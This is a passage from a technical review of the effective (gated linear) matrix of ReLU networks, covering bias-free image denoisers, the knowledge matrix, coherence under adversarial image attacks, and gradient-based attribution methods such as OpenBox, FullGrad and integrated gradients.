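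The path kernel may explain why this hurts ReLU networks. If two images share no active unit in some layer, no path is active for both, so their path kernel is zero. In a very wide network with fixed gates, training on one image would leave the output for the other unchanged, so the network could memorise its examples without learning what they have in common. However, the penalty was strong and training ran for up to 2,500 epochs. The paper acknowledges that the penalty may have changed other properties that affect test accuracy.

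### What fixed gates take for granted

These findings limit what the effective matrix can explain, because its gates already depend on what the network has recognised in the image. With the gates held fixed, the matrix describes how the network computes its output after much of the classification is done. Measurements of how effective matrices cluster by class examine this dependence directly.

Theories of training with frozen gates have some support, because new weights can usually recover most of the accuracy when the gates come from a trained network. On CIFAR-10, using gates from the start of training instead lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points in the best network. The right time to freeze the gates is less clear. Srivastava and colleagues found on MNIST that the average unit at first changed state for about 20% of images from one epoch to the next, but for less than 5% after about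 three epochs. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, gates from epoch 60 still gave accuracy 7 points higher than gates from epoch 10. The networks and datasets differ, but a low rate of change evidently does not guarantee that the gates have stopped improving.

The magnitude test restores the recorded signs at every later layer, so it doesn't justify keeping the effective matrix fixed after changing the hidden activation.

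Images of the same class don't necessarily share a gate pattern either. He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, recorded the gates of entire networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Nearly every training image had its own pattern, even though simple classifiers could predict the class from the patterns. Images of one class therefore have similar gates, but an effective matrix computed for one is not guaranteed to be exact for another.

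## Measurements of the effective matrix in trained networks

Several researchers have computed the effective matrix of a trained network for many inputs and looked for structure. They have found the clearest structure so far in networks that remove noise from images. In image classifiers, they have examined whether the matrices cluster by class, and how they differ between inputs and between networks. All of these researchers fold the layers back to the input, so the matrix acts on pixels instead of a hidden activation.

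### Image denoisers without biases

A denoiser estimates a clean image from one with random noise added to every pixel. If the image has N pixels, A_0(x) is an N-by-N matrix whose row i contains the weights the network uses to combine the noisy pixels into output pixel i. Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019) used this matrix to analyse convolutional denoisers in *Robust and Interpretable Blind Image Denoising via Bias-Free Convolutional Neural Networks*.

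Mohan and colleagues first measured the effective bias c_0(x). It was small at the noise levels used in training, but at higher levels it grew very rapidly and the network denoised badly. They therefore removed every additive constant, including those in batch normalisation, so that the output became A_0(x) x, which scales with the input. The bias-free networks performed as well as the originals within the training range and kept working far beyond it. One network, trained on noise with a standard deviation of at most 10 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, still denoised well at 90. The researchers conclude that biases prevent this generalisation, but they do not fully explain how the bias-free networks achieve it.

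The rows of the matrix were local averages, with weights that sum to one. In smooth areas the average covered a wide neighbourhood, and near an edge it mostly avoided pixels on the other side. The neighbourhood widened as the noise increased. An image of two pixels shows why the matrix should depend on the image. If both pixels belong to the same smooth surface, a good matrix has 1/2 in every entry, so each output is the average of the two, which halves the total noise variance. Its singular values are 1 and 0, because it keeps what the pixels have in common and discards their difference. If an edge separates the pixels, averaging would blur it, so a matrix close to the identity is better, even though the identity itself removes no noise.

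Mohan and colleagues computed the singular values of the effective matrix for ten natural images of 40 × 40 pixels with noise of standard deviation 50. Most of the 1,600 values were close to zero. For the others, the left and right singular vectors were nearly the same, so the matrix was nearly symmetric. If the singular vectors matched exactly and every singular value were 0 or 1, the matrix would be a projection, which keeps everything in one subspace and removes everything perpendicular to it. Mohan and colleagues therefore describe the network as approximately projecting each image onto a subspace that depends on the image. Viewed as pictures, the singular vectors in this subspace resemble features of the clean image, and those with near-zero singular values look like unstructured noise.

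The subspace's effective dimension, measured as the sum of the squared singular values, fell on average roughly as 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. This sum equals the noise variance that the matrix lets through, divided by the noise variance of one pixel. The subspace contained almost all of the clean image, and the subspaces for low noise contained more than 95% of the axes found at higher noise. If the remaining error is mostly noise, the squared error is about σ² times the dimension, which makes it roughly proportional to σ. Doubling σ should therefore double the squared error, which would quadruple if the subspace were fixed. The networks' measured performance agreed with this prediction.

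The estimate assumes that the matrix is independent of the noise, although the noisy image determines which gates are on. Mohan and colleagues also call their interpretations "very local" because small changes in the image can turn gates on or off.

### The basis that a denoiser uses

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, continued this analysis with eigenvectors, the directions that a matrix only stretches or shrinks. If A_0(x) is symmetric, its eigenvectors e_k(x) are perpendicular to each other, and a bias-free denoiser computes

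f(x) = the sum, over k, of λ_k(x) (e_k(x)·x) e_k(x)

where λ_k(x) is the eigenvalue for e_k(x). The denoiser thus expresses the noisy image in a basis adapted to that image and multiplies each coefficient by its own shrinkage factor.

The near symmetry that Mohan and colleagues found is what a nearly ideal denoiser should show. The denoiser with the lowest mean squared error outputs the average of all clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by their probability. For Gaussian noise, the Jacobian of this denoiser is the covariance matrix of those clean images divided by the noise variance σ², so it is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. A large eigenvalue means that the clean image remains uncertain in that direction, and a zero eigenvalue means that it is known. Symmetry alone does not make a denoiser good, since the identity matrix is symmetric and removes no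 noise.

The theory also shows that a projection is too simple a description, because directions where signal and noise are comparable get intermediate shrinkage factors. For a fixed basis, if the clean image has coefficient a along some direction, the best factor is a²/(a² + σ²). With σ = 1, this is 0.9 for a = 3 and 0.2 for a = 0.5. The expected squared error along a direction is the factor times σ². For a = 0.5 this is 0.2, of which 0.04 is leftover noise and 0.16 is image content that the denoiser removed. The estimate of Mohan and colleagues counts only the noise, so it understates the error when many factors are intermediate.

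For a denoiser trained on faces, the eigenvectors were wave patterns that ran along the contours of the face and filled its smooth regions. Eigenvectors with smaller shrinkage factors had finer waves. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call these eigenvectors a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis. The clean image had large coefficients on only a small share of them, which makes shrinkage effective.

### From memorising to generalising

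Diffusion models generate images by applying a denoiser repeatedly, starting from pure noise. Kadkhodaie and colleagues used them to test whether denoisers memorise their training images. They trained pairs of networks, each with 7.6 million parameters, on separate sets of 80 × 80 pixel face photographs, then generated an image from the same noise with both networks in a pair. With up to 100 training images, each network reproduced images from its own set. With 1,000, some generated faces were distorted versions of training images. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that resembled neither training set, and the denoising error was the same on training and test images.

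The evidence for this change comes from errors and generated images, not from effective matrices. The matrices are part of the proposed explanation, which is that training favours harmonic bases and that these bases suit photographs. Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial images whose best basis they knew at least approximately.

The images in one set consisted of smooth regions separated by smooth contours. Theory shows that adaptive harmonic bases are close to optimal for such images, and predicts how quickly the error should fall as the noise decreases. The networks' error fell at close to the predicted rate, and the networks used adaptive harmonic bases.

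Another set contained disks that varied in only five ways: horizontal position, vertical position, size, disk brightness and background brightness. At low noise, an ideal matrix has five eigenvalues that are not close to zero, one for each kind of variation. The first five eigenvectors of the trained network's matrix matched these variations well, but the network also preserved several wave patterns along the disk's edge and in the background. The number of these extra patterns increased as the noise fell, so the error fell more slowly than it should have.

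Kadkhodaie and colleagues also scrambled the pixels of every face in the same way. An ideal denoiser would perform just as well, because it could undo the scrambling, but the convolutional networks did much worse. The disks and the scrambled faces are good evidence that the basis reflects the network's inductive biases as well as the data. The researchers give no formal definition of the class of bases, but they suspect that the waves come from the convolutions and the adaptation to contours comes from the ReLUs.

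### A later denoiser that is far from symmetric

*Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (Markou, 2026) describes a newer bias-free network with 0.82 million parameters. It uses leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative values by 0.1 instead of setting them to zero, so its gates take the values 1 and 0.1. Scaling the input scaled the output by the same factor, up to rounding error, and the network still denoised at three times the highest noise level in its training. But its Jacobian J was clearly asymmetric. The norm of J minus its transpose, which would be 0 for a symmetric matrix, was 0.93 times the norm of J. If this is the Frobenius norm, the antisymmetric part of J accounts for about 22% of its squared norm.

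Removing biases therefore does not by itself produce a nearly symmetric matrix. The result comes from a single trained network, and Markou did not test which design choice caused the asymmetry. Clipping the noisy pixels to the valid range during training may have contributed, because the argument for symmetry assumes Gaussian noise and the clipped noise was no longer exactly Gaussian.

Markou notes that because the network's Jacobian is asymmetric, the convergence guarantees of some image-restoration algorithms do not apply to it. Thiry and Guth (2024), in *Classification-Denoising Networks*, avoid this problem by building the denoiser from the gradient of a single learned function, which makes its Jacobian symmetric. However, their network uses GELU, so its layers do not fold exactly into one matrix.

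### Do the matrices of a class cluster?

The gates of a trained classifier carry much of the information about an image's class, so images of the same class might also have similar effective matrices. Ye examined this on MNIST, using a network with three hidden layers and no biases, followed by a linear classifier. The effective matrix here maps the input to the last hidden activation, so it excludes the classifier. Ye computed it for 1,000 test images before and after training and plotted the results with t-SNE, which places high-dimensional points on a plane so that close neighbours tend to stay close.

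Before training, the digits 0 and 6 were already partly separate from the rest, while 4, 7 and 9 were mixed together. After training, most classes occupied their own compact regions. The digit 1 formed several clusters both before and after training. Ye interprets these clusters as specialised processing for different ways of writing the digit.

The plots are weak evidence for these conclusions. The sizes of t-SNE clusters and the gaps between them have no reliable meaning, and a plot's appearance can depend on the method's settings. Ye gives no measure of clustering in the original space, such as the share of nearest neighbours with the same label, and makes no comparison with the raw images, which also cluster by digit. This comparison matters because there is separation even before training. Similar images turn on similar units even when the weights are random, which could also explain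 the clusters for the digit 1.

Ye's definition of the matrix makes clustering even more likely. The matrix includes the gates of the last hidden layer, so it has a row of zeros for every unit that is off, and those gates can be read from it. Srivastava and colleagues had already classified MNIST images from last-layer gates about as accurately as the network itself. Testing whether the matrix contains anything more would require comparing it with the gates alone.

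### The knowledge matrix

Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, studies a version of the matrix that also includes the input and the effective bias. For a network with d inputs and C classes, the knowledge matrix is

M(x) = [J diag(x) | c]

Here J is A_0(x), c is c_0(x), and diag(x) is the diagonal matrix with the input's values on its diagonal. Column i of J is multiplied by input value i, and c is attached as an extra column. Each row of the result sums to one logit. If we treat the hidden activation in the worked example with biases as the input, J is (1, -3), c is 4 and the input is (2, 1). The knowledge matrix is then (2, -3, 4), which sums to the output, 3. For an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes and 224 × 224 colour images, M has 1,000 rows and 150,529 columns. Armenta points out that, for ReLU networks, M contains the same numbers that an established attribution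 method produces when applied to every class, plus the bias contributions.

If no input value is zero, dividing each column of M by its input value recovers J, so M determines the linear map that the network computes around x. If an input value is zero, its column of M is also zero, and the matching column of J can't be recovered from M. Armenta also proves the converse. If x does not lie on a wall between regions, two networks that compute the same function near x have the same knowledge matrix M at x, even if their architectures differ.

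The exception for walls is necessary because two networks that compute the same function can have different M at a wall. For example, a network can compute f(x) = x directly, or as ReLU(x - 1) - ReLU(1 - x) + 1. At x = 1, the direct version gives M = (1, 0). In the other version both gates are off, so only the bias remains and M = (0, 1).

Relabelling the hidden units does not change M. Neither does rescaling a unit, which means multiplying its incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. Both operations change the hidden activations but not the function the network computes.

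Hidden activations also lack some information that M contains. In the version of the example without biases, replace the first unit's weight row (1, -1) with (2, -1) and give the unit a bias of -2. At (2, 1) its pre-activation is still 4 - 1 - 2 = 1, so all activations and the output stay the same. But J changes from (1, -3) to (3, -3), so the network responds differently to nearby inputs. Armenta proves that such changes exist for most networks.

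M does not determine the weights. A network with one input and two hidden units can compute 3·ReLU(x) with path values of 1 and 2, or with 1.5 and 1.5, and M is the same in both cases. M also depends on preprocessing. Shifting all inputs by a constant and compensating in the first-layer biases changes M, even though the network's output for every original image stays the same. Two networks whose outputs are almost equal everywhere can also have very different knowledge matrices, because functions can be close in value but differ greatly in slope. So the near-identical faces from the two denoisers of Kadkhodaie and colleagues do not prove that the denoisers' effective matrices agree.

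### What changes at a hidden layer

None of these studies measured A_l for a hidden layer l. Some of their results would carry over and others would not.

The singular values of A_0 depend only on the network's function, but those of A_l also depend on how the weights encode it. If the weights in the worked example are rescaled to make the first hidden value ten times larger, the hidden activation becomes (20, 1) and the effective matrix becomes (0.1, -3). The function is the same, but the matrix's singular value changes from 3.16 to 3.00. Comparing hidden-layer spectra between networks therefore requires a convention for the scale of each unit.

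If A_l has low rank, so does A_0, because A_l is one of its factors. But A_0 can have low rank even when A_l does not, because the earlier layers may already have discarded information. The denoiser results therefore do not show which layers remove the noise. The eigenvector analysis also does not apply directly to most hidden layers, because A_l is square only if layer l has as many units as the network has outputs. Even then, its rows correspond to outputs and its columns to hidden units.

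Like the rows of the knowledge matrix, the rows of [A_l diag(h_l) | c_l] sum to the logits. Rescaling a unit leaves this matrix unchanged. In the example, its first entry is 2·1 before rescaling and 20·0.1 afterwards. Armenta proves that distances between hidden activations cannot account for changes in the logits, since rescaling a whole layer can change these distances by any amount without changing the logits, but this result concerns only the activations. Unlike the knowledge matrix, the hidden-layer version has no fixed set of columns. Relabelling units reorders the columns, and networks of different widths have different numbers of them, while pixels mean the same thing in every network.

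### Changes that the logits do not show

Because the rows of M sum to the logits, any change in M between two inputs splits into two parts. The visible part spreads the change in each logit evenly over the d + 1 columns. The invisible part, Q, is the remainder, and its rows sum to zero. The two parts are perpendicular, so

‖ΔM‖² = ‖Δf‖²/(d + 1) + ‖Q‖²

where Δf is the change in the logits and ‖ΔM‖ is the Frobenius norm of the change in M. Armenta summarises the split with a ratio called coherence, (‖Δf‖/‖ΔM‖)².

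Without biases, M in the worked example is (2, -3, 0) at the input (2, 1). The table shows three moves from that input, none of which flips a gate.

| New input | Change in M | Change in output | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 0.5) | (1, 1.5, 0) | 2.5 | 1.92 |
| (5, 2) | (3, -3, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Changing a single input value within a region always gives a coherence of 1. Changes to several values can reinforce or cancel each other, and within a region the coherence can be as high as the number of inputs. In the move to (5, 2), the entire change in M is invisible, but J and c stay the same. This is a counterexample to Armenta's description of the invisible part as recording real changes in the local linear map.

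Because the output is continuous, gate flips contribute only to the invisible part. When the input in the example crosses the wall at (2, 2), M jumps from (2, -6, 0) to (-2, -2, 0), but its entries still sum to -4.

### Adversarial images

An adversarial image has a small change designed to make a classifier fail. Armenta computed the coherence of such changes for six attacks, with 110 to 200 usable pairs of clean and adversarial images for each combination of network and attack. FGSM takes one step based on the gradient, while PGD and APGD take many steps within a fixed limit. CW and DeepFool look for a small change that flips the class, and Square searches at random without gradients. The table gives median coherences for the three main networks and for AlexNet, an older, shallower network.

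| Attack | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-121 | GoogLeNet | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.030 | 0.061 | 0.050 | 0.453 |
| PGD | 0.100 | 0.216 | 0.203 | 1.72 |
| APGD | 0.113 | 0.192 | 0.228 | 1.28 |
| CW | 0.024 | 0.027 | 0.037 | 0.168 |
| DeepFool | 0.016 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.099 |
| Square | 0.015 | 0.027 | 0.018 | 0.228 |

In the three deep networks, every median coherence for attacks is below 0.23. Pixel changes with independent random signs would have an average coherence of 1 if no gate flipped, and attacks might be expected to have a higher coherence because they choose pixel changes that work together. Gate flips are a plausible reason for the low values, because each flip can change M without changing the logits. In a small test on VGG, another image classifier, pairs with more flipped gates tended to have lower coherence after Armenta controlled for the size of the logit change,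 with rank correlations between -0.30 and -0.34. The test did not control directly for the size of the pixel changes, and Armenta still treats the explanation as a conjecture.

Ranking the attacks by coherence gave nearly the same order across six networks, with an agreement of 0.921 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Ranking them by the size of the logit change alone gave better agreement, 0.975. DeepFool and CW barely cross the boundary between classes, while PGD and APGD push far past it, and this difference explains most of the order. On a larger set of images and three networks, coherence gave the more consistent ranking, so the matrix may add information beyond the size of the logit change, but there is little evidence for this.

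### Comparing three architectures

Researchers usually compare two networks through their hidden activations, which requires either matching up the units or using a similarity measure that ignores their arrangement. Armenta tested how such measures react when the function does not change. For this test, Armenta rescaled the hidden units of the three main networks by random factors between 0 and 2 and compared the last hidden activations before and after on 25,000 images. None of the eight measures that returned a result gave a perfect match. CKA, a widely used measure for which 1 means identical, gave 0.90 to 0.94. Armenta acknowledges that canonical correlation analysis, which the test did not include, would have given a perfect match.

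Knowledge matrices can be compared without such a measure, because their shape depends only on the numbers of inputs and classes. Armenta subtracted one network's matrix from another's for each of 25,000 images. The next table gives the average distance per entry, along with CKA and a distance between the networks' predicted class probabilities.

| Pair | Distance between knowledge matrices | CKA similarity | Distance between predictions |
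|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet | 0.0107 | 0.358 | 0.388 |
| ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121 | 0.0169 | 0.442 | 0.342 |
| DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet | 0.0180 | 0.539 | 0.354 |

ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet have the closest knowledge matrices, yet their hidden activations are the least similar by CKA and their predictions differ the most. This mismatch may be due to scale, because the distance is not adjusted for the overall size of the matrices, so a network with larger entries will seem far from every other. Armenta reports that DenseNet-121's last hidden activations have more than three times the squared size of the others', and both pairs that include this network have large distances. Armenta claims only that the matrices can be compared without alignment, not that the comparison ranks architectures correctly, and three pairs with no adjustment for scale are not enough to support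 a stronger claim.

### Two negative results

Leblanc, Rasolomanana and Armenta introduced the knowledge matrix in 2024 and proposed using it to detect adversarial images. Armenta's later paper tests this proposal with AlexNet on CIFAR-10, using 16 attacks and six standard detectors. The score is the probability that a detector ranks an adversarial image as more suspicious than a clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. Five of the six detectors scored higher with the last hidden activation than with the knowledge matrix. The sixth scored 0.550 with the knowledge matrix and 0.512 with the hidden activation, both close to guessing.

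With the best detector for each attack, the hidden activation scored higher than the knowledge matrix on all 16, averaging 0.918 against 0.798. An existing method that uses several hidden layers reached 0.937. One detector's score fell from 0.817 when it used 16 singular directions of the knowledge matrix to 0.590 when it used 512. A complete description of the local function is evidently not enough to make a representation useful for this task, and the extra detail may make it harder for a simple detector to find the relevant differences.

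The other negative result concerns counterfactuals, which are inputs changed so that they would receive a different label. Armenta used J to calculate the smallest total pixel change that should raise a chosen class's logit 0.1 above that of the source class, while keeping every pixel in its valid range. In all 54 cases, across the three ImageNet networks, the change altered the image's activation pattern and did not produce the intended change of class.

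Minimising the total change makes this failure more likely because it concentrates the change on the most influential pixels. Every solution pushed at least one pixel to its limit. PGD also relies on local derivatives, but it takes small steps and recomputes the derivatives after each one. Armenta suggests either following the solution from region to region or requiring the image to stay in its original region. Staying in the original region would make the calculation exact, but that region may not contain any image that the network assigns to the other class.

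## Using the effective matrix to explain single predictions

If a network rejects someone's loan application, that person may want to know which inputs mattered and how much. The effective matrix splits the output exactly into one contribution per input. It is less clear whether these contributions explain the prediction, because they describe only what happens once the gates are set.

### Contributions that add up to the output

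Each logit is the sum of the contributions from the units of layer l, plus the effective bias. A unit contributes its activation times its entry for that logit in the effective matrix. Researchers call this product gradient times activation, or gradient times input when l = 0. Armenta's knowledge matrix contains these products for every class, and attribution graphs for language models use similar products.

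In the worked example with biases, the output of 3 splits into contributions of 2 and -3 and an effective bias of 4. One layer later, the three units output (1, 0, 2) and contribute 2, 0 and -2, and the output bias adds 3. Both splits sum exactly to the output. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, writes out such a split for the input and every hidden layer. VGG-16 gave the gazelle class a score of 23.7 for a photograph of a gazelle, and each layer splits that score differently.

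Biases can account for much of the score. ResNet-50 gave the same photograph a score of 18.3, but at many layers the activation contributions summed to a negative number, and the later biases made up the difference. In a version retrained without biases, the contributions at each layer added up to the score of 20.2.

For a classifier, a pixel's contribution to a single logit can be misleading, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A pixel that raises every logit equally has no effect on the predicted probabilities, however large its contributions are. To explain why a network scored one class above another, one should subtract the second class's row of the matrix from the first's before multiplying by the activations.

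### OpenBox

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) presents OpenBox, an explanation method based on the effective matrix from the input. It works for any piecewise-linear activation function. For each unit, OpenBox uses the slope and intercept of the linear piece that applies. For a ReLU, the slope is the gate and the intercept is zero, so the closed form of the network's output is the softmax of A_0(x) x + c_0(x).

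OpenBox explains class i with row i of the effective matrix, without multiplying the row by the input x. All inputs in a linear region therefore get the same explanation, whereas the products would vary with x. OpenBox also uses the linear inequalities that determine the gates to explain why an input belongs to its region. The coefficients of these inequalities show which pixels turn a gate on or off. Chu and colleagues discard the inequalities that the others imply.

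Chu and colleagues tested OpenBox on networks with only ten hidden units, trained to tell ankle boots from bags or coats from pullovers. They compared it with LIME, which makes many altered copies of an input and fits a simple model to the network's outputs. On 600 test images per task, OpenBox reproduced the network's probabilities exactly, as it must. LIME's models did not match them and were far off for coats and pullovers. The researchers then compared each image's explanation with that of its nearest neighbour. OpenBox's explanations were identical for about half of the images, while LIME's were much less consistent.

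A third test is more informative because OpenBox could have failed it. Chu and colleagues set the pixels with the largest weights to zero and measured how much the prediction changed. Zeroing pixels can flip gates, so an exact matrix does not guarantee success. Zeroing the pixels OpenBox selected changed the prediction more than zeroing those LIME selected. However, this test used networks trained to have sparse, non-negative weights. These networks were close to linear classifiers, since a single region contained more than 98% of the training images in both tasks.

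In larger networks, He and colleagues found that nearly every training image had its own activation pattern, so a guarantee that inputs in the same region get the same explanation would rarely apply to two real images.

### Full gradients and the limits of a map

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, start with networks without biases, where the output equals the gradient times the input. They prove this without using the product of matrices. Multiplying the input x by 1 + ε, for a tiny ε, multiplies the output f(x) by the same factor, so the output changes by ε f(x). This change also equals ε times the inner product of the gradient and x, so f(x) must equal that inner product.

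To include biases, one can treat each bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. This gives

f(x) = (gradient with respect to x) · x + the sum, over all biases b, of b × ∂f/∂b

The last sum is the effective bias, with a separate term for every bias in the network. The stored averages in batch normalisation also act as biases, and Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones.

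Most explanation methods return a saliency map, which has one score per input value. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that such a map cannot in general be both complete and weakly dependent on the input, although both properties are desirable. A map is complete if one can calculate f(x) from the map and x. It is weakly dependent on the input if it depends only on the weights and bias of the linear region containing x, which makes it constant within each region.

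For an input with D values, the function on a region has D weights and one bias, but the map has only D numbers, so two different local functions must share a map. For example, x + 1 and x + 2 have the same map when the map is the gradient. If the map were complete, functions that share a map would give the same output everywhere in the region, but they do not. A similar argument applies if the map only has to account for the difference between f(x) and the output at some baseline input.

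The gradient does have both properties if the network has no biases, or if the map explains only the difference from a baseline in the same region. The counting step also assumes that the map varies continuously with the weights and bias. Without that assumption, a map could have both properties by interleaving the digits of two numbers to store them as one. Such a map would be unreadable, so the result still holds for maps that people might want to look at.

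The full set of gradients avoids the problem because it has more than D entries. But to draw a picture, Srinivas and Fleuret take absolute values, rescale each layer's contributions, enlarge them to the size of the image and add them together. The resulting map, FullGrad, no longer adds up to the output, but it did well in tests. When they blacked out the pixels that each method ranked lowest, VGG-16's output changed least with FullGrad's ranking. When they removed the highest-ranked pixels from CIFAR-100 images and retrained a classifier, its accuracy fell most with FullGrad's ranking.

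Grabska-Barwińska questions whether exactness explains this success. She removes pixels from an image, least important first, until the network changes its classification, and uses maps made for other images as a control. In VGG-16, maps based on activations did better than maps based on biases at every layer, and a combination of the top three layers did better than her version of FullGrad. ResNet-50 kept more than 99% of its performance when retrained without biases. Its activation contributions then added up to its output, but its best maps did not improve. The choice of layers apparently mattered more than whether the contributions added up.

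### Checking a network region by region

The same local models can help find weaknesses in a whole network. Sudjianto and colleagues listed all the regions that contained training examples and checked how many examples each had and which classes they came from. They then merged neighbouring regions with similar coefficients, absorbed small groups into larger ones and fitted a new linear model to each group.

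The table shows three of their datasets. The region counts come from one network per dataset, and the last three columns are averages over 100 repetitions. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Higher AUC and lower squared error are better.

| Dataset | Examples, 80% for training | Regions with training data | Regions with one example or one class | Models after merging | Network's test score | Score after merging |
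|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two concentric circles | 2,000 | 530 | 84.9% | 9.4 | AUC 0.917 | AUC 0.872 |
| Boston house prices | 506 | 155 | 52.9% | 4.0 | error 0.0074 | error 0.0079 |
| Credit applications | 9,871 | 7,423 | 98.2% | 1.6 | AUC 0.800 | AUC 0.805 |

In the credit data, almost every training example had a region to itself. Sudjianto and colleagues doubt that local models for such small regions are reliable. All regions share the network's weights, so a local model depends on more than its own examples, but so few examples can hardly test it. Several of the larger local models ranked the whole training set better than they ranked the examples in their own regions. This suggested that one linear model would be enough, and merging the local models confirmed it. In the circles data, where the boundary is curved, merging reduced accuracy.

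Sudjianto and colleagues also studied mortgage defaults, using a network with two hidden layers of five units. Merging reduced the network's 62 regions to three groups and raised the test AUC from 0.832 to 0.839. In the largest group, the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the property's value mattered most. In a smaller group, where 90% of borrowers defaulted, the most important factor was whether the borrower was already behind on payments.

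Lenders often have to show that a better credit score never raises the predicted risk. Region-by-region coefficients suit this task, because a continuous function that slopes downwards in every region decreases everywhere. But Sudjianto and colleagues examined only regions with training data, so a new applicant could fall into an unchecked one. The merged models are also new models that only approximate the original network. The p-values for merged regions probably overstate the certainty, because the same data had already shaped the regions.

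### What an exact sum leaves out

Requiring the scores to add up to the output is a weak constraint. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out that it gives a single equation with as many unknown scores as there are inputs, so infinitely many sets of scores satisfy it. Gradient times activation stands out among these because it follows the network's own arithmetic, but it does so only with the gates held in their current states, so its scores miss any effect an input has by switching a gate.

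Srinivas and Fleuret discuss the function f(x) = 1 - ReLU(1 - x). At x = 0 the output is 0. At x = 2 the gate is off and the output is 1, all of which comes from the output bias. So x gets no credit for the output at x = 2, even though raising x from 0 to 2 caused the whole increase.

Two units are enough to build a switch that never gets credit while it is on. Let s be a signal between 0 and 3, let t be a switch, and let

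f(s, t) = ReLU(s + 6t - 3) - ReLU(6t - 3)

The network outputs s when t = 1 and 0 when t = 0. At (2, 1) the pre-activations are 5 and 3, so both gates are on, and the output is 2. The effective matrix is (1, 6) - (0, 6) = (1, 0), and the effective bias is -3 + 3 = 0. The contributions are 2 for s and 0 for t, which sum exactly to the output. But setting t to 0 would turn both gates off and reduce the output from 2 to 0.

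The omission can be large in real classifiers. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested networks that received the image only through their gates. Once the gates are fixed, every pixel's contribution in these networks is zero, yet they classified images almost as accurately as ordinary networks.

OpenBox's inequalities partly solve this problem. In the two-unit example they are s + 6t > 3 and 6t > 3, which show that t keeps the gates on. This works well for ten hidden units, but a large network can have thousands of inequalities or more, and they do not show which gates matter for the output.

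### Averaging gradients along a path

Another remedy is to look at more than one region. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients in 2017. The method averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual input. For each input feature, it multiplies the average by the difference between the actual and baseline values. These contributions add up to the difference between the two outputs.

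In the two-unit example, take the path from (0, 0) to (2, 1). Both gates are off for the first 3/8 of the path, only the first is on until the halfway point, and both are on after that. The derivative with respect to t is 6 while only the first gate is on and 0 otherwise. That stretch is 1/8 of the path, so t gets 6 × 1/8 = 0.75. The derivative with respect to s is 1 for the last 5/8 of the path, so s gets 2 × 5/8 = 1.25. The switch now has some credit, but how much depends on the baseline:

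| Baseline (s, t) | Output at baseline | Contribution of s | Contribution of t |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

All three explanations are exact, but they answer different counterfactual questions, so someone has to decide which question is relevant.

Explanations can now also differ within a region. The points (2, 0.6) and (2, 1) have the same matrix, effective bias and output, but with baseline (0, 0) the contributions at (2, 0.6) are 0.93 for s and 1.07 for t, which reverses the ranking at (2, 1). Srinivas and Fleuret use a similar reversal to criticise integrated gradients. Their example function has jumps, so no ReLU network could compute it, but the two-unit network shows that their objection is sound.

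Wang and colleagues note that in ReLU networks without biases, integrated gradients with a zero baseline equals gradient times input. Scaling the input by a positive factor switches no ReLU on or off, so the gradient is the same all along the path. For ReLU(s + 3t) - ReLU(3t) at (s, t) = (2, 1), both methods attribute 2 to s and 0 to t, even though changing t to -1 would reduce the output from 2 to 0. A zero baseline also assigns zero attribution to the black parts of an object, because they do not differ from the baseline. Gradient times activation has the same weakness at a hidden layer, where a unit that is off always contributes zero.

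Wang and colleagues review several ways to choose a better path. One averages over many baselines, and another leaves out the part of the path where the output has already levelled off. A third uses the nearest input that the network assigns to a different class as its baseline. It does this because an input's own region may lie far from any class boundary, and its matrix may then have little to do with the decision. They report that visual noise remains a problem for all of these methods.

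### Explanations that jump

The contributions can jump at the boundary between two regions even though the output does not. In the worked example without biases, the contribution of the first hidden value changes from 2 to -2 at (2, 2), although the value itself stays the same.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for small pixel changes that altered the explanation of an image classifier's prediction as much as possible without altering the predicted class. The gradient is constant within a region, so it gives the search no direction to follow. They therefore used a smooth substitute for the ReLU to find the changes, then gave the altered images to the original network. In one case, the highlighted area moved from a truck to a cloud above it.

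Even random noise had a large effect. On 512 ImageNet images, Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8, normally on a scale of 0 to 255. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This was true for plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, although integrated gradients was the hardest to manipulate deliberately. For plain gradients, the whole change must come from ReLU gates and max-pooling choices, since nothing else can alter the matrix.

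Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that barely visible changes to the input can turn an explanation into almost anything while the output stays nearly the same. They trace this to the curvature of the surfaces on which the output is constant. In a ReLU network, these surfaces are flat within each region and bend sharply at the walls.

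Ghorbani and colleagues partly defend the explanation methods by arguing that a gradient correctly describes the network's sensitivity at each of the two images, and that the network itself behaves differently at them. They are right, and the same is true of the effective matrix. But if an invisible change to a scan causes a different part to be highlighted, a doctor still cannot treat the highlighted part as the reason for the diagnosis.

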